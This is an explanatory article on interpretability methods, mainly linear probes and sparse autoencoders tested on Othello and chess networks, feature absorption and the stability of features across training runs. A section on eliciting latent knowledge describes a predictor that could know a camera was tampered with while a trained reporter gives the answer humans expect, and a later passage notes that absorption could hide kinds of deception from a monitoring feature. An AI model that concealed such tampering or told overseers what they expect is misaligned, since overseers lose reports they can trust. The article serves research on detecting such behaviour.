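# Discovering unanticipated variables in a neural network's model of the world

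## Why a probe cannot find a variable nobody has named

A neural network learns by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers should represent. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent after training. Much of it concerns world-state variables, which are facts about the situation behind the input, such as which disc lies on a square of a game board or who is using a chatbot. These facts help with prediction, so a network may encode them even when the input never states them.

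Researchers usually read one of these variables with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal numbers. To train it, they have to name the variable, list its possible values, and supply examples labeled with the correct value. They therefore cannot train a probe for a variable they have not anticipated. This problem arises even in a board game, where every fact about the position is easy to compute.

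### Probing a network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only to predict a legal next move. Its input was the sequence of squares played, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and included no board, colours or rules.

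After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Othello-GPT has eight layers. At each position in the move sequence it holds a list of 512 numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. The list at one layer and one position is an activation; the running list, as it passes up through the layers, is the residual stream. Within a layer the update has two steps:

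x_mid = x + attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier moves, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information gathered at the current move. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a score for each possible next move.

A linear probe for one square computes p = softmax(Wx), where x is the activation, a list of 512 numbers, and W is a table of weights with one row each for black, white and empty. Each row gives a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. To fit the probe, researchers run the frozen network over many games, pair each activation with the true state of the square, and adjust W until the probabilities match. They then test the probe on positions they held back. Each row of W is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far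 an activation points along it.

The true states came from a short program that replays the moves and labels each of the 64 squares black, white or empty. People chose these variables. The 512 numbers may also encode whose turn it is, which discs have just changed colour, or some quantity no Othello player has thought of, but a probe that can only output black, white or empty cannot reveal any of these.

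With these labels, the linear probes' error never fell below 20%, close to the roughly 27% that Li and colleagues measured on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form. They also showed that the network used this representation. When they edited an activation until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit.

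### Mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023), Neel Nanda described finding a different answer by examining single neurons. He changed the last move of a partial game, then copied neurons' values from the original run into the altered one, one neuron at a time, to see which would restore the original prediction. One neuron in the sixth of the eight layers restored about 75% of the difference. Nanda looked at the positions where it was most active. Square D1 was white and E2 black when Black was to move, and the reverse when White was to move. The neuron was responding to an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's own disc on E2.

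So the network encoded "mine" and "theirs", not black and white. In hindsight this is the natural choice, since Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for each. It is also close to the worst case for a linear probe with colour labels. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

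c = m × t

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of m and t, but no weighted sum has the same sign as their product in all four cases. A nonlinear probe can itself compute the product, and Nanda suspected that the earlier nonlinear probe had done so.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then compared the two sets of labels on the same network:

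| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A probe could reach 75% without detecting the colour of any disc. Roughly 53% of squares in the data are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a stricter test, comparing each probe with a "floor", the accuracy available from a simple description of the input alone. For Othello, the description recorded who had placed each disc and ignored later colour changes. It gave 80% accuracy on black, white and empty, more than the linear probe's 74% in Garg's rerun. When the labels were mine and theirs instead of black and white, the floor was 81% and the linear probe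 reached 99%.

The new directions also made it possible to control the network. Adding one vector to the residual stream at each layer switched a disc's owner and left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same relative encoding, and their linear probe worked even on a single-layer network.

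Everyone involved already knew that the contents of the squares mattered, had perfect labels for them, and could have swapped black for "mine" with a few lines of code. The idea of doing so came from one odd neuron, and the better probe came only after that. Nanda and colleagues drew the same lesson, warning of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

The linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" give 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, but they don't show that "mine" on one square is related to "mine" on another. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) fitted a probe with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a matrix, computed from the activation, that binds squares to states. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared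 with 98,304 for the separate directions, which could be recovered from the new probe. The 192 directions therefore look like projections of a more orderly structure. Again, researchers had to suspect the structure and design a probe for it before they could find it.

Later work has added variables to the list, but people thought of each one first. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network marks the discs that change colour on the current move, and found that it does, which they called unexpected. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for stability. A disc is stable if it cannot change colour for the rest of the game, an idea that Othello players know well but earlier studies of the network had not examined. Du and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions without labels, but to recognise stability in the dictionary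 they first had to write a rule for it and label 104,000 board positions. The matches varied between training runs, and Du and colleagues allow that they may have found a mixture of simpler properties, such as edges and corners. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes to distinguish three kinds of illegal move, which they took from the rulebook.

### From a board to the world

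Othello has a rulebook, so an investigator could in principle test for every variable that occurs to an Othello player, but there is no such list for a model that predicts events in the real world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. The system then picks the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences may let a thief tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond after it is gone. The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if its internal state somehow reflects the tampering.

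An investigator will train a probe for camera tampering only if someone suspects it. The probe can be trained on simple cases, where people can see what happened, but people cannot label the serious cases, because the plan is too complicated to follow. The predictor may also use different variables from a person's. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a human variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside a robber's pack", where the predictor might instead record what occupies each point in space. The human variable is then a function of many of the predictor's variables, much as colour in Othello-GPT is a function of ownership and turn.

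Christiano and colleagues call the wider problem eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including facts its overseers cannot check. They worry mainly that the system will learn to give the answer a human would give after watching the footage, which matches the honest answer in every case people can label correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that a training strategy that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others may produce one that simulates the evaluation, even if every evaluation during training was correct. Elicitation in this form starts from a question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, whereas discovering an unanticipated variable also requires finding the question.

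### What "unanticipated" can mean

The word covers three situations, and they call for different remedies.

Often the concept is familiar and only its relevance is unexpected. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *Position* that a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing beforehand that it predicts how many people click on a headline. In their terms, a concept is the input to a probe and should be the output of discovery. Disc stability in Othello is an example of a familiar concept whose relevance was unexpected, and camera tampering in the vault would be another. An ordinary probe can test for such a concept once somebody has thought of it.

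The concept can also be familiar while the network encodes it in unfamiliar coordinates, as with "mine" and "theirs". This case is more misleading, because the investigator does train a probe, and a poor score looks like evidence that the network lacks the variable or holds it in an unusual form. Nanda and colleagues offer a thought experiment about gravity in which the natural variable depends on the observer. Gravity's strength depends on the square of the distance between two bodies. If a network stores the squared distance, a probe for that quantity will find a linear code, but an investigator who probes for distance will find a nonlinear one.

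The hardest case is a variable that people have no word for. Nobody can label examples of it, and a method that reports its findings in language may miss it or describe it with the nearest available phrase. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are good at finding unknown concepts, but in practice they define a concept by a description in ordinary language. That definition suits the headline example but excludes a variable that has no word. Othello-GPT provides no clear example, because each variable in the studies above has a short English description once somebody has found it.

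### Represented, used, believed

Suppose some method does find a variable. A chatbot receives a message in English, and something in its activations seems to indicate that the user's first language is Russian. This could mean three things, each a stronger claim than the last.

The variable is *represented* if one can read it from the activation. But a successful probe may have found little more than the text. If the message mentions a childhood in Moscow, for example, a simple count of its words would also predict the variable. Garg rechecked published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open chatbot. The probes scored between 94% and 98%, but a classifier that saw only fragments of the conversation's text scored between 92% and 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so we cannot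 tell from the scores whether the model represents its users.

The variable is *used* if it changes what the model does. If researchers remove the Russian component from the activation and the model stops slipping Russian words into its replies, the model was using that component. The edits to Othello-GPT are strong evidence of this kind, although a model can use a variable only partly. Late in the game, the network often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also relies on shortcuts. Even then, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves.

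The variable is *believed* if the model treats it as true of its actual situation. A chatbot helping with a novel may represent "Russian speaker" because a character is one, and use it to write her dialogue, without taking the user for a Russian speaker. Neither a probe nor a single edit would distinguish this from a belief about the user. To tell them apart, one would want to know whose first language the variable describes, and whether it has the same effect in other contexts where the fact should matter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that philosophers have no generally accepted account of knowledge, and models an agent's beliefs formally as a causal model of the world. Researchers can still test for consistency, and networks can fail such tests. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games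 predicted a certain next move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board.

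## Testing sparse autoencoders on games with a known board

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that reconstructs another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions. It learns the dictionary without labels, so nobody has to name a variable beforehand, but someone then has to judge whether the directions mean anything. This is difficult for a chatbot because there is no list of right answers, whereas the board provides at least a partial list for a network trained on Othello or chess. Researchers can train an SAE without showing it the board, then count how many facts about the board the dictionary represents.

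### More concepts than dimensions

Single units of a neural network often respond to several unrelated things, so the 512 numbers in an Othello-GPT activation may not each stand for one concept. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own number.

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Cao and colleagues note that two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.035, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If one concept is active at strength 1, a readout along another concept's direction therefore picks up about 0.035 of it. A few such errors do little harm, but hundreds at once would obscure the concept being read.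 Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that only a few concepts are active on any one input.

The three states of an Othello square take two independent directions to represent, so the whole board needs only 128, which would not by itself force a network into superposition. But whatever else the network tracks, such as legal moves or patterns of discs, has to fit in the same space. A probe can still find the board state because its training labels identify which directions to look for. Without labels, the concepts need not line up with individual activations or with any set of perpendicular axes.

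### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and gives every entry in the dictionary a strength:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e has one row for each entry, b_d and b_e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + b_d

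Each d_i is a direction in activation space. A feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction d_i and its strength f_i on each input. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 entries for activations of 512 numbers. With so many entries there are countless ways to rebuild the same activation, so the training loss has to favour some over others:

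loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ (f_1 + f_2 + ...)

Here ‖x − x̂‖ is the reconstruction error, the sum of the strengths is the L1 penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. Every direction d_i has length 1, because otherwise doubling the directions and halving the strengths would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Two combinations rebuild it exactly:

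1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6), with an L1 cost of 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8
2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), with an L1 cost of 2

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the penalty determines the result, and it is lower for the single diagonal entry. That result is correct if the network has one concept along (0.6, 0.8), but wrong if it has two separate variables along the axes that both happen to be high at once. The diagonal entry has the lower penalty either way, because a diagonal is always shorter than the two sides added together. The penalty therefore favours merging variables that often occur together, such as those for neighbouring squares on a game board.

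The L1 penalty also makes strengths too small, an effect known as shrinkage. If the loss uses the squared error, as many versions do, the best strength for the diagonal entry minimises (2 − a)² + λa, which gives a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE reports 1.9 where the true value is 2. Several variants try to avoid this:

- A gated SAE uses one calculation to decide which entries are active and another to set their strengths, and applies the penalty only to the first.
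- p-annealing, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced, replaces each strength in the penalty with f^p and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. In the example, the two costs change from 2.8 and 2 to about 2.14 and 1.15, so the penalty comes closer to simply counting active entries.
- A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero: f(x) = TopK(ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)). With K = 1, only the diagonal entry can rebuild the example exactly.

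The result also depends on the scale of the activations, because a large direction contributes more to the error than a small one. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, tested this on artificial data in which each sample was the sum of two of 16 known directions in eight dimensions. They then stretched some coordinates by up to 100 times relative to others, which loses no information, and measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. The match averaged 0.84 when they trained the SAE in the original coordinates and about 0.5 in stretched ones. Removing the stretch helped or hurt depending on how they had made the data, and in a real network nobody knows which coordinates are right.

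### Reading a feature

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) ran 1.2 million Othello positions through a small network and took the 2,048 that most activated a given feature. It then tallied where the last move fell, which moves were legal, who owned each square and which discs had just flipped. For one feature, all 2,048 positions followed a move at f-1, so the paper interprets it as "the current move is f-1". It used tallies because people easily see false patterns in single boards.

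The examples that activate a feature most strongly can still give a partial picture of it. Adam Karvonen's blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes a feature from a chess network. When the feature was active at all, there was a white knight on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop on g4 79% of the time. The figure for the bishop rose to 98% when the feature was above half its maximum strength. The feature could stand for the knight, for both pieces, or, as a reader of the post suggested, for a chess opening that tends to put both pieces on those squares.

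### Nine features out of 180

In an early test from 2024, researchers looked for the simplest kind of match, one feature for each state of each square. They trained their own copy of Othello-GPT on 640,000 games. It was much weaker than the original, and 5% of its moves were illegal, but it still represented the board linearly. They used AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 square states. The other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are occupied from the start.

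The researchers then trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on layer 6 and compared every feature with every state. Nine of the 180 states had a feature that passed 0.9.

All nine features detected whether a square was empty. The SAE found almost nothing about who owned each disc. Its best feature for ownership scored 0.86, and that was for a corner square, where discs never flip. Empty squares and corner owners are easy to work out from the list of moves, but finding the owner of a disc elsewhere usually requires simulating the flips.

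Later runs that used earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the count to 33. Another team, using Li and colleagues' original network, informally reported very similar results at layer 6, so the weaker copy was probably not the main cause.

In the same year, He and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that dictionary learning finds all *types* of features that probes had found. They trained a network with six layers and 128 numbers per activation, and fitted a separate dictionary to the output of each attention and MLP step instead of to the residual stream. Early layers had features for the current move, middle layers had features such as "f-1 is the opponent's piece", and the last layer had features for empty squares and legal moves.

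That is a much weaker claim than finding all the features. One feature for one square is enough to establish a type, and He and colleagues did not count how many squares had one. They also describe a feature that stood for the state of six squares together, which would fail a test that looks for one square at a time. About 75% of the entries in each of their dictionaries were never or almost never active. In some late layers, the average number of active features came close to 128, the number of dimensions, so the decomposition was not very sparse. He and colleagues attribute these problems to both their training settings and the game, which uses many concepts at once.

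### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues made the comparison more systematic. They trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess network of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games written as text. They also wrote code to check about a thousand properties of a position, such as "my knight is on f3" or "there is a pinned piece", and then scored the SAEs in two ways.

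Both scores rely on precision and recall. A feature's precision for a property is the share of its active positions in which the property holds. Its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is active. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Coverage* finds the single best feature for each property and averages their F1 scores:

coverage = average over properties g of (highest F1 of any feature for g)

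*Board reconstruction* measures how well the features together predict the board. On 1,000 training games, the scoring code labels each feature with every property that the feature predicts with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 new games, the code predicts that a property holds whenever any feature with that label is active, then computes F1 for the whole board.

A feature that responds to a combination of pieces scores badly on coverage but well on reconstruction. Suppose a feature is active only when there is a white knight on f3 and a white pawn on e4, and that it is active in 30% of the positions with a white knight on f3. For the knight, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 is only 0.46. It is still useful for reconstruction because it is never active without the knight, and other features can cover the remaining 70% of positions.

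The best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained for the contents of the squares were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(A breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives lower chess scores for the SAEs, 0.41 and 0.67, and does not explain the difference.)

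The top row is a control, an untrained network with random weights that has the same architecture and is given the same moves. An SAE on its activations recovers very little of the board, so the high scores in the rows below must come mostly from what the network learned in training. Linear probes still score higher than SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs miss some of the information in the activations.

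For chess they also scored properties that matter for tactics and for the rules:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction | SAE reconstruction, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| There is a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
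| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

En passant is a rare pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares. The SAE learned a feature that detects it without being given a label for it, which is the best evidence here that an unsupervised method can find a specific concept. The score for the queen is just as high but is much weaker evidence, because the random network nearly matches it. Move number and patterns in the text are enough to predict whether the queen is still on the board. For pins and forks, the linear probe also does poorly, so the SAE may have failed to find these concepts or the network may not represent them linearly. Karvonen and colleagues don't determine which explanation is correct.

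### Why the results differ

Most of the gap between 33 square states and a reconstruction score of 0.95 comes from how each team counted a match. In the earlier test, a feature had to detect one square state with few misses and few false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the limit on misses. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen justifies this by noting that chess experts remember realistic positions well and random ones poorly. This suggests that they store patterns rather than single squares, and a network might do the same. The low coverage scores fit this idea. The same dictionary could produce both results if it had few features for single squares and many for groups of squares.

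The SAE's features for groups of squares are probably mixtures of the directions that the probes use, rather than a second copy of the board that the network stores as patterns. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a second linear copy and found none. The researchers trained a probe that read the board with 99.4% accuracy after layer 5, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new one. The new probe scored 33%, which is chance for three states. The worked example shows why an SAE would make such mixtures whether or not the network treats the group as a unit. An SAE can only list combinations and, unlike the probe that Lee and colleagues built, cannot record that its features share a square or a colour.

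The scale of the coverage score is uncertain. Cao and colleagues reused the scoring code and found that, for Othello, it ignores empty squares and so scores only 128 square states, but still divides by 192. The highest possible coverage is therefore 0.667. If the published 0.52 was calculated this way, the average over the 128 scored states was about 0.78, and the probes' 0.99 is not on the same scale. If the network's own units are combinations, an SAE that copied them perfectly would also score well below 1, and Karvonen says it isn't clear what the maximum should be.

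The features an SAE finds also depend on the layer. In He and colleagues' network, features for the board appeared mostly in the middle layers and features for legal moves at the end, which makes sense for a network that has to output a legal move. Du and colleagues mapped SAE features across all eight layers of an Othello-GPT and found corners and edges in layer 1, then more of the centre in layers 2 and 4. They conclude that SAEs give more distinct and disentangled features than probes, but their evidence does not support a ranking because they did not score both methods on the same measure. For SAEs, they counted features with an AUROC above 0.7, a much lower threshold than 0.9. For probes, they counted neurons that pointed in a similar direction to the probe.

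Du and colleagues' two strongest matches for disc stability in layer 2, with AUROCs of about 0.95, are both for corner squares. A corner disc is stable as soon as it is placed, so their rule for stability there is the same as "this square is occupied". A feature could score 0.95 on a corner square without representing anything about the future of the game.

The type of SAE makes a large difference, although its effect is hard to isolate. Cao and colleagues compared eight types in their work on detecting illegal moves. At default settings, these used from about 33 to 1,808 active features per activation, so the team chose versions with similar sparsity, between 184 and 260. Reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. But some of these SAEs were trained on raw activations and others on rescaled ones, and Xiao and Wilson found that rescaling alone can change which features an SAE finds.

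Finally, the scores depend on the labels, which researchers must choose even though the SAE is trained without them. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE features, like successful probes, usually track "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white, so they scored Othello that way. In chess, they used only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" always means white. If they had used black and white labels for Othello, even a perfect feature for "my disc on D1" would have scored badly, as the first linear probes did.

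### Features outside the list

All of these tests train the SAE without the board and use the board only for scoring. Coverage counts only the best feature for each property, so at most 128 of the 8,192 features affect the result for Othello's 128 square states. The score would be the same whether the other 8,000 or more features were meaningless or included a concept that no player has thought of.

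There are hints of such features. In the test that found nine matches, one feature that matched no single square was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly active when E2 to E6 were. This pattern is easy to describe, but it was not one of the 180 states, so the feature didn't count as a match. A person noticed it by looking through the boards. Karvonen and colleagues show a chess feature that responds when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, and another that is active for a knight on e2 or e7. They suspect that the second represents a single concept, an opponent's knight one square from its own back rank, whichever color the opponent is playing. They also report that many features reflect only surface properties of the input, such as a particular token. A score based on the board doesn't measure how many of the thousands of features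 are like this.

The published scores also come from the best of hundreds of SAEs, and someone studying a chatbot would have no board to use in choosing the best one. The usual substitutes are how well the SAE rebuilds the activations and how few features it uses. These help somewhat, since the SAEs with the highest board scores did well on both. But a researcher could not have used them to tell dictionaries of 4,096 entries from dictionaries of 8,192, although the larger ones recovered more of the board.

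Coverage and reconstruction also test only whether a variable is represented, not whether the network uses it.

A harder test would use a hidden variable that doesn't describe any particular square. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) created such a variable by training each network on a mixture of two games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line, so the same moves can lead to different boards depending on the game. The network has to infer which game is being played, and the correct probability is known at every move. From layer 5 onwards, linear probes recovered that probability with about 90% fidelity. The network also used this information to predict moves. Among moves that were legal in only one of the two games, the ordinary game's share of the predictions was 0.48, and steering a few components could change it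 to 0.68 or 0.01. However, Chawla and colleagues had built the variable into the training data themselves and looked for it only with probes. They did not test whether an SAE trained on the same activations would find it.

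## Would another run find the same features?

Someone studying a chatbot has no game board to score a dictionary against, but can train the SAE again. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, so a run with a new seed uses the same activations but starts from different numbers. If the network has one definite list of variables and the SAE recovers it, the two runs should end with the same features.

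### When only one dictionary fits

In some conditions, mathematics guarantees a single answer. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, considered data that really does come from a sparse dictionary. Each data point is y = Aa, where the m columns of A are directions and a is a list of m strengths, at most k of them nonzero. Their main requirement, the spark condition, is that no point has two different sparse recipes:

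if Aa₁ = Aa₂, and a₁ and a₂ each have at most k nonzero entries, then a₁ = a₂

The earlier example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) passes this test for k = 1 but fails for k = 2, because two different combinations of these directions gave the same activation. If the original dictionary passes the test and there is enough data, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every point exactly from k entries must match the original, apart from the order and scale of its entries.

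The theorem can require a very large number of samples. One version requires k + 1 random samples for every possible choice of k active entries. With 16 directions and two active at a time, there are 120 pairs, so 360 samples suffice. An SAE with 16,384 entries and 64 active has more than 10^180 combinations, far more than any body of text contains. Fewer samples might be enough, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not a minimum. Real SAEs also reconstruct activations only approximately. A unique answer is therefore possible in principle, but the theorem can't guarantee that a particular SAE has found it.

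Without sparsity or a similar assumption, the data can't determine a unique set of features, even in principle. Rotating the axes of two independent standard normal quantities by 45 degrees gives two new quantities, each a mixture of the old ones, with exactly the same joint distribution. Nothing in the data favours the original pair. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any two or more independent continuous factors. An unsupervised method can therefore separate the factors only by making assumptions about both the model and the data. Sparsity is one such assumption: if each factor is usually zero, a mixture of them is zero less often, so the original factors can be told apart from the mixtures.

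Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, none of them SAEs, on seven image datasets, using six methods and 50 seeds. The seed and the training settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels.

The newest theory, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026), compares dictionaries of different sizes. It postulates that a model builds its representations as sparse sums of "atomic" features. If inputs explore the combinations of atoms richly enough, a smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. The paper also proves that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will recover the most common ones first, if its sparsity is right and no atom always accompanies another (a separate theorem covers hierarchies).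 This guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, quadrupling the dictionary only doubles the number of atoms guaranteed. But the theory predicts that features in a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, which earlier theory did not predict.

### Variables that occur together

The exception for atoms that always occur together is serious. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and in the training text everything blue is square and everything square is blue. The activation is then always (1, 1). As in the earlier example, the L1 penalty is lower for one entry along the merged direction (0.71, 0.71), at about 1.41, than for two separate entries, at 2. The dictionary then contains a single "blue square" feature, and nobody inspecting it could tell that the network represents colour and shape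 separately. Training again would produce the same merged feature, because it has the lower loss every time. Only data with a blue circle or a red square could separate the two.

When variables sometimes occur apart, the size of the dictionary matters. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need another word, "nosidewalk", and would save nothing. A small dictionary is therefore better off with separate words. A large one can afford both. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six entries describe them with two active at a time, but nine entries, one for each combination, need only one. The larger dictionary is sparser and further from how the network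 stores the information. (A merged entry is exact only while the two strengths keep the same ratio, which is why the uniqueness theorem can rule it out for sufficiently varied data.)

A one-way dependence is enough to cause trouble. The word "short" always starts with S, though most words that start with S are not "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, active in 5% of samples, appear only alongside another that was active in 25%. The SAE gave the rarer feature an entry pointing along the sum of the two, and the entry for the common feature switched off whenever the rarer one was present. The average L1 cost explains why:

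kept apart: 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30
absorbed: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to that word, activates instead and carries some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed feature 1085, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they first deleted the "starts with S" component from the feature, removing the rest made little difference. So the model did represent and use the fact that "short" starts with S, even though feature 6510 missed it.

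Absorption could make a newly discovered variable harder to monitor. A feature that appears to mean "deception" might not activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own feature, and looking at the examples that activate the first feature most would never reveal this. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the pairs had the highest possible average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions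 gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared. Adding more runs increased the number of matched features slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. The overlap between runs was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

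Many of the unmatched features look meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly well where the feature was active. The closest feature in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would not have known this feature existed.

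In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they measured what share of the other 95 runs contained a similar direction. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, which they call stable, and about 10% recurred in no more than 5%, which they call unstable. Training on ten times as much text as usual still left about 8% of features unstable.

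The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one, but deleting the stable ones still had a much larger effect on both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned a "substring" 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, so many unstable features seem to track fragments of spelling.

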